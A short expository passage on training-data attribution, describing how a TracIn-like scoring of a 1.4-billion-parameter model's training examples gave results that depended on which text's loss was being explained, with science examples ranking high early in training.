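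An example can also move a model toward its final parameters without supporting any particular prediction. When Nishida and colleagues scored the 1.4-billion-parameter model's training examples with a method like TracIn, the results depended on the text whose loss they tried to explain. Science examples were strongly overrepresented among the top scorers for science text early in training, when the other score placed many of them at the bottom.
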